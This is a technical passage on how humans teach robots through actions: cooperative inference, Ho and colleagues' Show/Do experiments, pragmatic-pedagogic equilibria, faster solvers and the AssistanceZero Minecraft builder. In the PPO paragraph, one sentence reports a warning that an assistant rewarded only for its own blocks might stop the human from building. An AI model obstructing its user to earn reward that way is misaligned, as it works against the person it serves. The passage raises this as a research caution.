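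*Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, 2018) extended the convergence result to tables of any shape, provided that no row or column is all zeros, so the number of examples need not equal the number of hypotheses. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) covers unequal starting probabilities, and *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) covers a series of examples, with the teacher and learner updating the same table after each one.

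The rounds can converge to a single answer that is not a good one. If the walker strays onto forbidden grass 10 per cent of the time, both matchings become possible, so the index must stay below 1. Wang and colleagues show how to find the limit from the cross-ratio, which stays the same in every round. Here it is the product of the probabilities in the right matching divided by the product in the wrong one, or (0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.1) = 9. In the limit each action indicates its proper meaning with the same probability p, so (p/(1 − p))² = 9 and p = 3/4. After seeing pavement, the robot's belief that grass is allowed falls from 0.36 to a limit of 0.25 over the rounds. After seeing grass, its belief falls from 0.83 to 0.75, so the extra reasoning makes this action less informative.

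Wang and colleagues also prove that small changes in the starting table do not destabilise the limit, which matters because two people rarely start from identical assumptions. But a fairly small change can still have a large effect. The limiting belief after pavement is zero if the walker never strays, but 0.09 if she strays 1 per cent of the time.

Boltzmann choice gives every action some probability, so a table built from it always allows more than one matching. The human and robot therefore cannot reach a perfect code if the human teaches in strict proportion to the robot's beliefs. If she teaches more selectively, with α = 2, each round squares the cross-ratio, and the pair approach a perfect code even if they start from noisy behaviour.

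### Showing versus doing

Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether people teach through their actions as the theory predicts. In their model, a person who is only doing a task follows Boltzmann choice, and an observer infers the reward function from her path by Bayes' rule. A person who is showing the task picks a whole path j for the reward function R according to

P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α.

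Their first experiment had 59 usable participants and a grid with three possible goals. One goal was in the lower right corner, and another was above it. Someone heading for the upper goal could go right and then up, or up and then right. Someone heading for the corner would also go right first, so the model favours going up first. One group only had to reach the goal. The other had to show a partner where it was, with a bonus that depended on how well the partner did. For the two goals where the route mattered, the showing group took the more informative route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the other group. The showing group also swerved more on the way to the corner, which the model did not predict.

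In the second experiment, participants had to teach something that a learner could use elsewhere. Sixty people recruited online moved around a grid towards a yellow goal worth 10 points, at two cents a point. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Everyone first practised with all eight, learning by trial which colours were safe and then applying this on a new grid without feedback.

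Ho and colleagues then divided the participants into two groups and told both which colours were safe. The "Do" group earned points for completing the task. The "Show" group earned points the same way, but were also told that another person would watch their path and use that knowledge on a separate grid. That person's points would be added to the participant's own bonus. Two participants had missing data, which left 29 in each group.

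The Do group mostly took efficient routes. People in the Show group went out of their way to cross several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth where two safe colours met.

| Measure | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy, where higher means more varied) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits on coloured tiles, after the first one | 0.82 | 0.87 |
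| Average number of returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The teaching model fitted the Show group's paths better than ordinary planning did, even when Ho and colleagues let the planning model be as noisy as necessary. This suggests that people in the group weren't just moving more randomly. The planning model fitted the Do group's paths better.

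Ho and colleagues also gave both sets of paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which recovered the true rewards more accurately from the Show paths. A literal learner can therefore benefit from a pedagogic human even if it does not model her as teaching. Milli and Dragan later used these paths to compare literal and pragmatic robots.

### What observers gain by knowing

In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) showed the same 464 paths to human observers, who judged which colours were safe. Only some of the observers knew that the person they were watching was trying to communicate. Watching a Show path instead of a Do path multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5, while knowing about the intention to communicate multiplied them by only 1.14. Most of the benefit therefore came from the demonstrator's actions rather than the observer's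 knowledge of her intention.

In a further experiment, 80 people crossed grids with green "jumper" tiles that could carry them over a dangerous red tile. The jumpers on each grid were either strong, carrying a player two squares three times out of four, or weak, doing so one time in four. Players lost one point for each step and ten for each red tile they landed on. People in the Show group also had to convey which kind of jumper was present, and won or lost 50 points depending on their partner's answer. They jumped more often than the Do group and were more willing to jump where they might land on red.

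A risky jump is informative even when it fails, because only someone who thought the jumpers were strong would try it. This works only if the observer considers what the demonstrator was trying to do. When the researchers simulated a demonstrator whose observer could follow cause and effect but not intentions, the demonstrator jumped more than usual but took no extra risks. People's behaviour thus suggests that they expect observers to think about their intentions. The Show paths more than doubled the observers' odds of being right about the jumpers, but knowing that the demonstrator was communicating made no detectable difference. The researchers say this may be because observers had only two possibilities to tell apart and the paths already left little room for improvement.

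The observer's knowledge appears to matter more for children. Ho, Cushman and colleagues reanalyse a 2012 study by Butler and Markman in which an experimenter dropped a magnetic wooden block, a "blicket", onto some paperclips by accident, placed it there deliberately but silently, or placed it there after saying "Look, watch this". The children then received blickets that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds tried harder to pick up paperclips with these if the experimenter had spoken to them first, and they behaved similarly in the other two conditions. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

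Reading actions as teaching also has a drawback. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) argue that teaching helps children learn the target material quickly but narrows the hypotheses they consider. A child who assumes that a helpful teacher would have shown her everything worth knowing has little reason to look further. The pragmatic robot makes a similar inference when it sees someone walking on the pavement and concludes that the grass is forbidden.

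### Two reasons to teach

A person may teach because she wants the learner to know something, or because an informed partner will do more of what she wants. Milli and Dragan draw a similar distinction between two versions of learning from demonstrations. In cooperative inference, the human and robot's payoff depends on how accurately the robot identifies the reward function. In an assistance game, their payoff is the reward the robot then earns, so knowledge has value only if it changes what the robot does.

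Teaching for accuracy can lead to different behaviour from teaching for reward. Suppose the robot watches the human take one walk, then makes several trips alone. Compared with taking the pavement, it gains 1 point by crossing allowed grass and loses 10 by crossing forbidden grass, so it will cross only if its belief that grass is allowed exceeds 10/11. Seeing her use the pavement leaves that belief at 1/3 or lower, so if grass is forbidden, further rounds of reasoning make the robot more accurate without changing its route. Now suppose grass is allowed, but walking on it would take the human out of her way and lose her 3 points. If the robot has ten trips to make, her demonstration is worth 10 points, so she should walk on the grass. If it has two, the demonstration is worth only 2 points, so she should stay on the pavement and leave the robot uninformed. A teacher who aimed only to make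 the robot's belief accurate would walk on the grass in both cases.

Many models of teaching reward the teacher directly for what the learner comes to know. In Milli and Dragan's simulations, the pedagogic human receives the ordinary reward for her actions plus κ times any increase in the robot's belief in the true reward function. The weight κ represents how much she cares about teaching and doesn't depend on whether the robot has any use for what it learns.

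Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, built a similar reward into two artificial agents that stacked blocks with simulated robot arms. Suppose the goal is to bring a blue block close to a green one that lies beside a red one. Moving the blue block would leave it unclear whether the goal concerned green or red, so a good teacher moves the green block to the blue one. The teaching agent learned to do this because it received a bonus whenever it could infer its own goal from its own movements. The learning agent was trained in the same way on its own movements. The researchers call it pragmatic, although it did not reason about whether the teacher was teaching. The pair learned faster and with less ambiguity than agents using standard demonstrations, especially when demonstrations were few. Because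 both agents were artificial, the experiment provides evidence about a training method but not about how people teach.

The experiments by Ho and colleagues cannot fully separate the two motives in people, because the Show groups always had a financial interest in their partner's success. Teaching also sacrificed almost no reward in the coloured grid, where safe tiles of every colour were worth the same, extra steps carried no penalty, and the two groups earned about equal rewards. In the jumper grids, teaching meant losing a few points, but 50 points depended on the partner's answer, so a purely self-interested player could also have found the loss worthwhile. Shafto's students came closer to teaching for its own sake, since they received course credit and had no partner whose success could benefit them. But the experimenters had asked them to be helpful, and clicking in the corner of a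 rectangle took no more effort than clicking in the middle.

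## The equilibrium between a noisy teacher and an interpreting robot

In the game that Fisac and colleagues solved in 2017, the human teaches the robot only because a robot that knows more about what she wants will do more of it. She makes random errors, described by a Boltzmann model, and the robot allows for them. The solution is a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium, a pair of strategies that fit each other. The human weighs each action by what it will achieve given how the robot will interpret it, and the robot interprets the action as coming from someone who chooses this way.

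The robot acts first in each turn, and the human sees its action before choosing her own, since people can usually tell what a robot is going to do once it starts moving. In the 2016 game the two act at the same time, and in the block-building game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac the human goes first. Under the 2017 order, the robot has to act without knowing what the human will do that turn, and it can respond to her signal only on its next turn. Fisac and colleagues also keep the assumption that she knows the robot's current belief.

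### Four linked equations

The central quantity, Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), is the total reward the pair can expect if the world is in state s, the robot's belief is b, the human's objective is θ, the two now take actions aᴴ and aᴿ, and both follow the solution from then on. In ordinary Boltzmann choice, Q does not depend on b. Including b lets the value of an action reflect what the robot will learn from it. If two actions bring a salad equally close to completion, but only one also convinces the robot that the cook wants salad, that action has the higher Q.

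The human follows Boltzmann choice over this value:

πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(βQ(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)).

This equation makes her pedagogic, although it has no separate term for teaching. As in the grass example, she gives up some efficiency to inform the robot whenever the better help it gives her later is worth more than the efficiency she loses.

After seeing her action, the robot applies Bayes' rule, with her choice probabilities as the likelihood:

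b′(θ) ∝ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) · b(θ).

A literal robot updates in the same way but with a different πᴴ, because it assumes that the human acts as if the robot already knew her objective. The pragmatic robot assumes that she knows how uncertain it is and takes that into account.

The robot takes the action with the highest expected value:

πᴿ(s, b) = argmax over aᴿ of Σ_θ b(θ) Σ_aᴴ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) · Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ).

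For each action, the robot averages Q over the possible objectives and the human's likely replies under each. Since Q includes the value of later turns, this average also accounts for the benefit of what the robot may learn. The robot may therefore wait a turn to let the human show what she wants, even though it gets no separate reward for gathering information.

The last equation says where Q comes from:

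Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) = R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ E[Q(s′, b′, aᴴ′, πᴿ(s′, b′); θ)].

This is a Bellman equation, which sets the value of acting now equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the position that follows. The rules of the world determine the next state s′, and the other three equations give the robot's next belief b′, its next action πᴿ(s′, b′) and the human's next action aᴴ′.

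### A belief update that depends on the future

These equations form a loop. The human's choice probabilities depend on Q, Q depends on the robot's next belief, and that belief depends on her choice probabilities.

The standard model for planning under uncertainty, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), does not have this loop. In a POMDP, an agent keeps a belief about something it can't see and updates that belief from observations. If a robot has an unreliable door sensor, the chance that the sensor reads "open" when the door is closed is a property of the sensor, so an engineer can measure it and write down the belief update before doing any planning. In the assistance game, the human takes the place of the sensor, and her actions depend on how the robot will interpret them. If the robot ignores pauses, she has no reason to pause, and the chance of seeing one changes.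 As Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out, the robot's next belief depends on her whole policy and not only on the action it has just seen. To interpret a pause, the robot needs to know how likely she would have been to pause if she had wanted something else.

Backward induction, which solves a game from its last turn to its first, still works here. On the last turn, learning has no later use, so Q is the immediate reward. A solver can compute the human's choice probabilities for every state and objective, then the robot's best action for every state and belief. It stores the resulting values and moves back one turn.

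On that turn, the solver already has the value of every position that might follow, including every belief the robot might hold by then. The only remaining loop is within the turn. The human's choice probabilities determine what the robot would believe after each of her actions, those beliefs and the stored values determine the value of each action, and the action values determine her choice probabilities. The solver looks for a set of probabilities that these steps leave unchanged. With two objectives and three actions, it must find six probabilities for each state, belief and robot action. It then stores the new values and moves back another turn.

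The result is a fixed point for each turn, like the one between Shafto's teacher and learner, except that this teacher tries to increase the pair's reward rather than shape the learner's belief. A turn can have more than one fixed point, so the solver needs a rule for choosing among them.

A belief can take any value between 0 and 1, so no solver can list them all. Fisac and colleagues solved their soup-and-salad game on a grid of beliefs. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) object in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this method does not guarantee the best solution and cannot handle large problems, and they offer faster algorithms.

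### One turn in the kitchen

In an invented example small enough to solve by hand, a robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to the cook wanting soup and 0.8 to her wanting salad. She can add spinach, which ruins soup, or wait. The robot then finishes one of the dishes, adding spinach to a salad if she hasn't. The right dish earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The example starts after the robot's first move, so only her choice and the robot's response remain.

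If she adds spinach, the robot can only make salad. If she waits, everything depends on what it does next.

| She wants | She adds spinach | She waits and the robot makes soup | She waits and the robot makes salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Salad | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A literal robot assumes that she acts as if it knew her objective. On that assumption a soup cook should wait, because spinach would ruin her soup. A salad cook has no reason to prefer either action, because if she waits the robot will add the spinach. At β = 5, the soup cook therefore waits with probability 0.993 and the salad cook with probability 0.5. When the robot sees her wait, its belief in soup becomes

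(0.2 × 0.993) / (0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33.

That is more than 0.2 but less than one half, so the robot makes salad. It also makes salad if she adds spinach. A cook who wants soup never gets it, so the pair make the right dish 80 per cent of the time, which is how often she wants salad.

Assuming that she was more rational would not help the robot, because its belief after a wait only approaches 1/3 as β goes to infinity. The human in the block-building game faces the same problem, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove the general limit that causes it for literal robots choosing between two objectives. Suppose an action is one of k equally good best actions under the true objective and one of m under its rival, and that every best action under the true objective is also best under the rival. If the robot starts with probability b on the true objective, its belief after seeing the action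 is at most mb/(mb + k(1 − b)). Here k is 1 and m is 2.

The pragmatic robot needs a fixed point, and the easiest way to find one is to guess and check. Suppose that it makes soup after a wait. Waiting then gets a soup cook her soup and costs a salad cook her salad, while adding spinach does the reverse. Either cook now has a whole success at stake. At β = 5, the soup cook waits with probability 0.993 as before, but the salad cook waits with probability only 0.007. After a wait, the robot's belief in soup is

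(0.2 × 0.993) / (0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.007) ≈ 0.97.

So the robot makes soup, as guessed, and the strategies are consistent. The pair now make the right dish 99.3 per cent of the time, whichever one she wants.

The salad cook does slightly worse than with the literal robot, which made salad whatever she did. Now she gets soup if she waits absent-mindedly. There is also an equilibrium in which the robot makes salad after every wait. Waiting and adding spinach would then be equally good for either cook, the robot would learn nothing from a wait, and the pair would be back at 80 per cent.

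### How reliable the human has to be

The good equilibrium depends on the cook being reliable enough. If the robot responds to a wait with soup, a soup cook waits with probability e^β/(1 + e^β) and a salad cook with probability 1/(1 + e^β), so a wait multiplies the odds on soup by e^β. The odds start at 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4, and the robot will prefer soup only if they end up better than even. A wait can therefore change the robot's choice only if e^β > 4, or β > ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

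| β | Literal robot's belief in soup after a wait | Pragmatic robot's belief in soup after a wait | Right dish, literal pair | Right dish, pragmatic-pedagogic pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 80% | 88% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 80% | 99% |
| Infinite | 0.33 | 1.00 | 80% | 100% |

At β = 1, the pragmatic robot learns even less from a wait than the literal one. If it planned to respond to a wait with soup, a wait would raise its belief that the cook wants soup to 0.40, and salad would still be the better choice. It therefore makes salad whether or not the cook waits. The soup cook foresees this and gains nothing by waiting, so she waits half the time, as a salad cook does. The literal robot expects her, with the same β, to wait 73 per cent of the time because it thinks waiting would get her soup.

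For any starting probability b on soup between 0 and 1/2, β must exceed ln((1 − b)/b). This threshold is about 0.41 if the robot starts at 0.4, and about 4.6 if it starts at 0.01. A robot that is nearly certain of the wrong dish will change its mind only if the cook hardly ever makes mistakes.

When the starting probability of soup is 0.4 and β = 5, a wait raises even the literal robot's belief in soup to 0.57, and it makes soup. But a literal cook who wants salad also waits half the time and then gets soup, so the pair make the right dish only 70 per cent of the time. A pedagogic cook who wants salad adds the spinach, which raises the success rate to 99 per cent without any change to the robot's choices. When the starting probability is 0.2, both players have to change, because neither a pedagogic cook with a literal robot nor a pragmatic robot with a literal cook succeeds more than 80 per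 cent of the time.

The example can also show when the robot should wait for the cook to act. Suppose it could instead finish a salad immediately, which is worth 0.8 on average. If the robot waits, it is more likely to make the right dish, but the dish arrives a turn later, so its value is multiplied by the discount factor γ. At β = 5, waiting is better if γ is above about 0.81. At β = 2, the cook's move is less informative, so γ has to be above about 0.93. Both figures account for the discounted reward giving her slightly less reason to be careful. If β is below ln 4, the robot should never wait, because nothing she does would change its choice.

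### What a wait can mean

Fisac and colleagues illustrate their solution with a longer version of this situation in ChefWorld, their simulated kitchen. The human wants soup, but the robot initially believes that she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. A literal robot plans ahead as a full POMDP solver would but doesn't infer that she wants soup, and the pair fail. A pragmatic robot reasons that if she wanted salad, she would have added spinach to confirm it, so she must want soup, and it completes the recipe with her. The human takes the same actions in both runs, so the difference comes entirely from how the robot interprets them.

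In that kitchen, she loses little by waiting. Malik and colleagues describe another kitchen where she gives up useful work to send a signal. A sandwich takes one portion of meat and two of bread, while tomato soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts by preparing meat. A literal human who wants a sandwich is equally likely to begin with meat or bread, and one who wants soup is equally likely to begin with any of its three ingredients. If both dishes are equally likely at first and she prepares bread, the probability of soup falls only from 1/2 to 2/5, so the robot still has little idea what to prepare next.

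In the equilibrium, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Someone working alone would never waste a turn like this. But preparing bread or meat might suggest soup to the robot, while waiting doesn't, because the robot knows she would have prepared tomatoes if she had wanted soup. A wait therefore means "sandwich" in this kitchen and "soup" in the other. The robot needs her whole policy to interpret a wait, because its meaning depends entirely on what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

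### Results in ChefWorld

Fisac and colleagues also computed solutions for ChefWorld with four recipes, which the robot initially considered equally likely. They compared a pragmatic-pedagogic pair with a literal human and a literal robot. The table gives the probability that each pair cooks the right recipe.

| Human | Literal pair | Pragmatic-pedagogic pair |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
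| Boltzmann, β = 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Boltzmann, β = 5 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Perfectly rational | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Even when the human is perfectly rational, the literal pair fail 29 per cent of the time. She makes no mistakes, so the cause must be ambiguity. Her efficient actions fit several recipes, and the robot finds out too late which one she meant. The pragmatic-pedagogic pair remove this ambiguity completely. Even with a fairly noisy human (β = 2.5), they do about as well as the literal pair do with a perfectly rational one.

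At β = 1 both pairs do badly, and the equilibrium adds only about five percentage points. The literal pair's 0.24 is slightly below the 0.25 that two flawless cooks could achieve by picking a recipe at random, because the human often gets her share of the cooking wrong. The robot can infer little from her actions, so she also has less to gain from choosing them well.

The largest gap is at β = 5. When a human with this β replaces a perfect one, the literal pair loses 25 points and the other pair loses fewer than 3. The human's choices are still noisy at β = 5 because a single step in a recipe seldom decides the outcome. If one action raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points compared with another, the human prefers it by odds of only 1.6 to 1. A literal human will therefore often take an action that happens to mislead the robot.

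With a pragmatic robot, a misleading action is more likely to ruin the meal, so its value is lower and a Boltzmann human takes it less often. For this reason, the salad cook in the one-turn example goes from waiting half the time to less than 1 per cent of the time. The same effect probably explains much of the resilience at β = 5 in ChefWorld. If so, the result depends on people being more careful with actions that the robot will read closely. The simulation assumes this by using Boltzmann choice and does not test it.

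The human in these results was a program that chose actions by the same rule, with the same β, that the robot used to interpret them. It also had access to the robot's belief at every step. The literal pair had a matching advantage, since their robot correctly expected a literal human. The table therefore compares two pairs in which each partner has a perfect model of how the other chooses. It shows how much a human and a robot could gain by reaching the equilibrium, but the 97 per cent figure does not predict how often a real cook would get her soup. The comparison also changes both players at once, so it cannot separate the effect of the human's teaching from that of the robot's interpretation.

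Fisac and colleagues cite the experiments by Shafto and colleagues as evidence that people are good at finding such equilibria. But the students in the rectangle experiment only had to place two points, and they had no real partner. A cook in ChefWorld has to choose informative actions over several turns while the food and the robot's belief keep changing. Each action that teaches the robot also has to help make the meal.

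## Computing solutions, from small games to large ones

Fisac and colleagues solved assistance games set in kitchens with two and four recipes. An assistant for everyday use would have to consider far more objectives, and the computation needed for an exact solution grows very fast with the number of objectives.

### One planner for two players

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the two-player game into a planning problem for a single agent. This agent is a program that chooses instructions for both players without access to the objective. It gives the robot a specific action. The human's best action depends on what she wants, so the program gives her a decision rule with one action for each possible objective. If she may want a sandwich or tomato soup, the rule might be "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup".

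Because the program sets the human's decision rule, it can interpret each of her actions and update its belief by Bayes' rule. This removes the circular dependence between her choices and the robot's interpretation of them, leaving an ordinary POMDP. The hidden state is the state of the world and the objective, an action is a decision rule for the human plus an action for the robot, and the observation is what the human does.

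Unfortunately, this POMDP has a huge number of actions. A decision rule picks one of the human's |Aᴴ| actions for each of the |Θ| objectives, so there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| rules, and the program can combine each with any of the robot's |Aᴿ| actions:

number of actions = |Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ|.

In the sandwich-and-soup kitchen of Malik and colleagues, each player can prepare bread, meat or tomatoes, or wait. With two recipes there are 4² = 16 rules and 16 × 4 = 64 actions. With five recipes there are 4,096 actions, and with ten about 4.2 million. Each new recipe multiplies the number of actions by four, although each player still has the same four choices.

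An exact solver must compare even more options because it compares whole plans, each consisting of an action now and a further plan for each thing the human might do next. Suppose there are only two ingredients, so each player has three actions. With two recipes, the program has 27 actions. A two-turn plan uses one of them now and one after each of the human's three possible actions, so there are 27⁴ = 531,441 such plans. With three recipes, there are about 43 million.

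### Computing the human's choice

Malik and colleagues found that the solver can list plans for the robot alone and calculate what the human would do under each, so it does not need to search through the human's decision rules.

Let σ be a plan in which the robot takes action aᴿ now and follows plan v(aᴴ) after the human does aᴴ. Once σ is fixed, the human knows everything that matters to her choice. She knows her objective, and the plan specifies how the robot will respond to each of her actions, so she doesn't need to work out what it will believe. The value to her of an action is

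Q(s, aᴴ, σ; θ) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · α_{v(aᴴ)}(s′; θ).

Here α_σ(s; θ) is the total reward the pair can expect from plan σ if the world is in state s and the objective is θ. The solver has already computed the values of the later plans v(aᴴ) by backward induction.

The ordinary Bellman update for a POMDP averages over what the agent might observe next:

α_σ(s; θ) = R(s; θ) + γ Σ_aᴴ P(aᴴ | s; θ) · Q(s, aᴴ, σ; θ).

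It needs the probability P of each human action in advance, and in an assistance game nobody has those probabilities until the robot has a plan. But here the solver does have a plan. A perfectly rational human takes her best action with probability 1, so the average becomes a maximum:

α_σ(s; θ) = R(s; θ) + γ max_aᴴ Q(s, aᴴ, σ; θ).

At the end, the solver weights each plan's values by the robot's starting belief and picks the plan with the highest total. It evaluates only |Aᴿ| actions at each step, which is 4 instead of 64 in the sandwich-and-soup kitchen. This reduction compounds over several turns. The two-ingredient kitchen has 3⁴ = 81 two-turn plans, regardless of the number of recipes.

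The method easily solves the one-turn kitchen from the previous section, where the robot gives soup a probability of 0.2. The robot has two plans, which differ in the dish it makes after a wait. If it makes soup, either cook can get her dish, so the plan is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1. If it makes salad, only a salad cook can get her dish, so the plan is worth 0.8. The solver compares these values and picks the first plan, which selects one of the two equilibria without having to guess at a fixed point.

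### Noisy humans in the same update

The update also works for a human who makes mistakes, provided that her choice probabilities depend only on the values Q. The solver replaces the maximum with an average over her policy π:

α_σ(s; θ) = R(s; θ) + γ Σ_aᴴ π(aᴴ | Q) · Q(s, aᴴ, σ; θ).

Under Boltzmann choice, the human's policy π is proportional to exp(βQ). With β = 5, the better plan in the one-turn kitchen is worth 0.993 under both objectives, the same as in the equilibrium. A human who chooses at random one time in ten and perfectly otherwise would fit just as well.

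Malik and colleagues prove that their update finds the best policy, but their proof relies on the maximum, so it covers only a perfectly rational human. With a noisy human, it is less clear what the best policy is. Suppose the robot already knows the objective, and the human can take either a good step that leads to a reward of 1 or a careless one after which the robot can still recover half of that reward. At β = 5, she takes the good step 92 per cent of the time, and the expected reward is 0.96. If the robot were going to recover nothing, she would take the good step 99.3 per cent of the time, and the expected reward would rise to 0.993.

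So the robot could do better by committing to a plan that it would have no reason to carry out once she had slipped. Value iteration, the standard way of applying the Bellman update, discards that plan early because rescuing is better whenever there is something to rescue. Most people would probably want this from a kitchen robot, even though it doesn't achieve the highest score.

### From minutes to fractions of a second

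The two updates differ enormously in speed. Malik and colleagues timed both on a kitchen with two ingredients.

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | out of memory (16 GB) | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Adding ingredients makes the game harder to solve than adding recipes does, because extra ingredients give both players more actions. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

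The same update can be used in two approximate solvers for larger games. One solver keeps values only for a sample of beliefs. Its standard version found nothing of value in an hour on a game with five ingredients, while the version with the new update solved games with five, six and seven. The other solver simulates many possible continuations of the game and concentrates on the promising ones. With four recipes, four ingredients and 30,000 simulations, its average score was 0.63 with the new update and 0.43 without it, though both figures varied a lot between runs. One of the kitchen games solved had about 10¹⁰ states.

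Another test used a Mars rover that a scientist steers for part of the day and that runs by itself for the rest. Only the scientist knows which rocks are worth sampling. On a five-by-five grid with four rocks, the competing methods ran out of memory as soon as the rover could take more than one step at a time. The new method took at most two hours to solve the version with two steps each. This is a big improvement, but the problem is still very small.

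In the sandwich-and-soup kitchen, the solver found the solution described earlier, in which the human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. With three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, pairs who played such solutions always made the right dish, while literal pairs failed up to half the time.

The human can signal a sandwich by waiting, and the pair can still finish it, because a sandwich takes three portions and they have four actions over two turns. Preparing bread would also have worked as the signal, since a human who wants soup always prepares tomatoes. The solver picked one of several equally good codes, and a real cook could not tell from the calculation which one it picked.

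Exact methods still could not solve long games. In a pilot study with people, Malik and colleagues limited the kitchen game to two turns because they could solve longer games only approximately.

### Instructions as well as actions

People usually talk to their helpers, but the cooks in these kitchens cannot. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) added language to assistance in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. Inverse planning means inferring a person's goal from her actions, and their method also uses her instructions.

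Language gave the human in this game a richer way to communicate, but Laidlaw and colleagues still count it among the earlier assistance games played on small grids, with about ten or fewer possible objectives and goals such as collecting gemstones. They also point out that its model of the human is based on planning, and that such models can differ significantly from real people.

### A house with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs

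Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game, set in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. The human wants to build a house and can see its design. The assistant can't see the design, but it can watch her and place or break blocks itself. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which holds air or one of nine kinds of block. Each player has more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any moment. A correct change to the building earns the pair one point, and an incorrect one loses them a point.

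Neither the 2016 reduction nor the update by Malik and colleagues is feasible with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The reduction would need a decision rule with an entry for each house, and even the update needs a separate value for each objective.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore fix a model of the human and look for the assistant's best response to it, instead of solving for both players. Finding this response is again a POMDP, but now the human is part of the environment. Fern and colleagues used the same arrangement for their kitchen assistant, with a far smaller set of goals.

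Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning in which the assistant improves by trial and error, but it failed. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the design usually puts blocks in the wrong place and loses points, so it learns to build almost nothing. The shared score made learning harder because much of it depended on what the human did. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, as did an extra incentive to place correct ones. But they warn that an assistant rewarded only for its own blocks may have a reason to stop the human from building so that it can do the work itself.

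### How AssistanceZero searches

AssistanceZero, the method that worked, separates guessing the design from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible future moves. AlphaZero can look ahead because it has the rules of the game, including how to determine the winner. An assistant isn't told what the human will do next or whether a block it placed is in the right position, so AssistanceZero's network learns to predict both. The network also estimates how promising each action is and how much reward is still to come.

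Before each move, the program simulates many continuations. Starting from the history h of the game so far, it tries the action aᴿ with the highest value of

Q(h, aᴿ) + c · π(aᴿ | h) · √(Σ_a N(h, a)) / (1 + N(h, aᴿ)).

Q(h, aᴿ) is the average result of that action in earlier simulations, N counts how often the program has tried each action, and π is the network's initial rating of the action. The second term favours actions that look promising but have seldom been tried, and c sets the strength of this preference. The program then draws a human action from its predictions, estimates the reward by averaging over the possible designs, and continues until it reaches a position it hasn't visited before. There the network estimates the remaining reward, and the program uses the result to update the averages for the actions that led there. Training adjusts the network to match the search's final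 choices more closely.

The program averages over the 10⁴⁰⁰ designs without listing them, by predicting the probability of each kind of block at each location. This takes only 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 numbers. These probabilities are enough to estimate the immediate reward because the score adds up block by block. If the assistant believes with probability p that an empty location should hold wood, placing wood there earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. Ignoring later benefits, it should place the wood if p is above one half.

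Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on houses they had not seen in training, with a simulated human who imitates recorded players.

| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

After training, the assistant did equally well with the search switched off and the network choosing alone, so the search was useful mainly for training the network. Memory was essential, since a version that couldn't remember earlier moves did not help at all.

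### Choosing a simulated human

How well a best response works depends on how accurate the model of the human is. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models using recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half the sessions the person built alone, and in the rest they built with an experienced player who could not see the design.

Two models learned to build by maximising reward, one using PPO with added randomness to approximate Boltzmann choice. Three learned to imitate the recordings. The last three used piKL, which combines imitation with search, so that the simulated human tends to choose actions that both earn points and resemble what a person would do. The table gives the best imitation and piKL models, which learned from all 18 sessions. Lower prediction error is better.

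| Model | Error in predicting people who build alone | House completed after 3 minutes | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (roughly Boltzmann) | 12.23 | 79% | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% |

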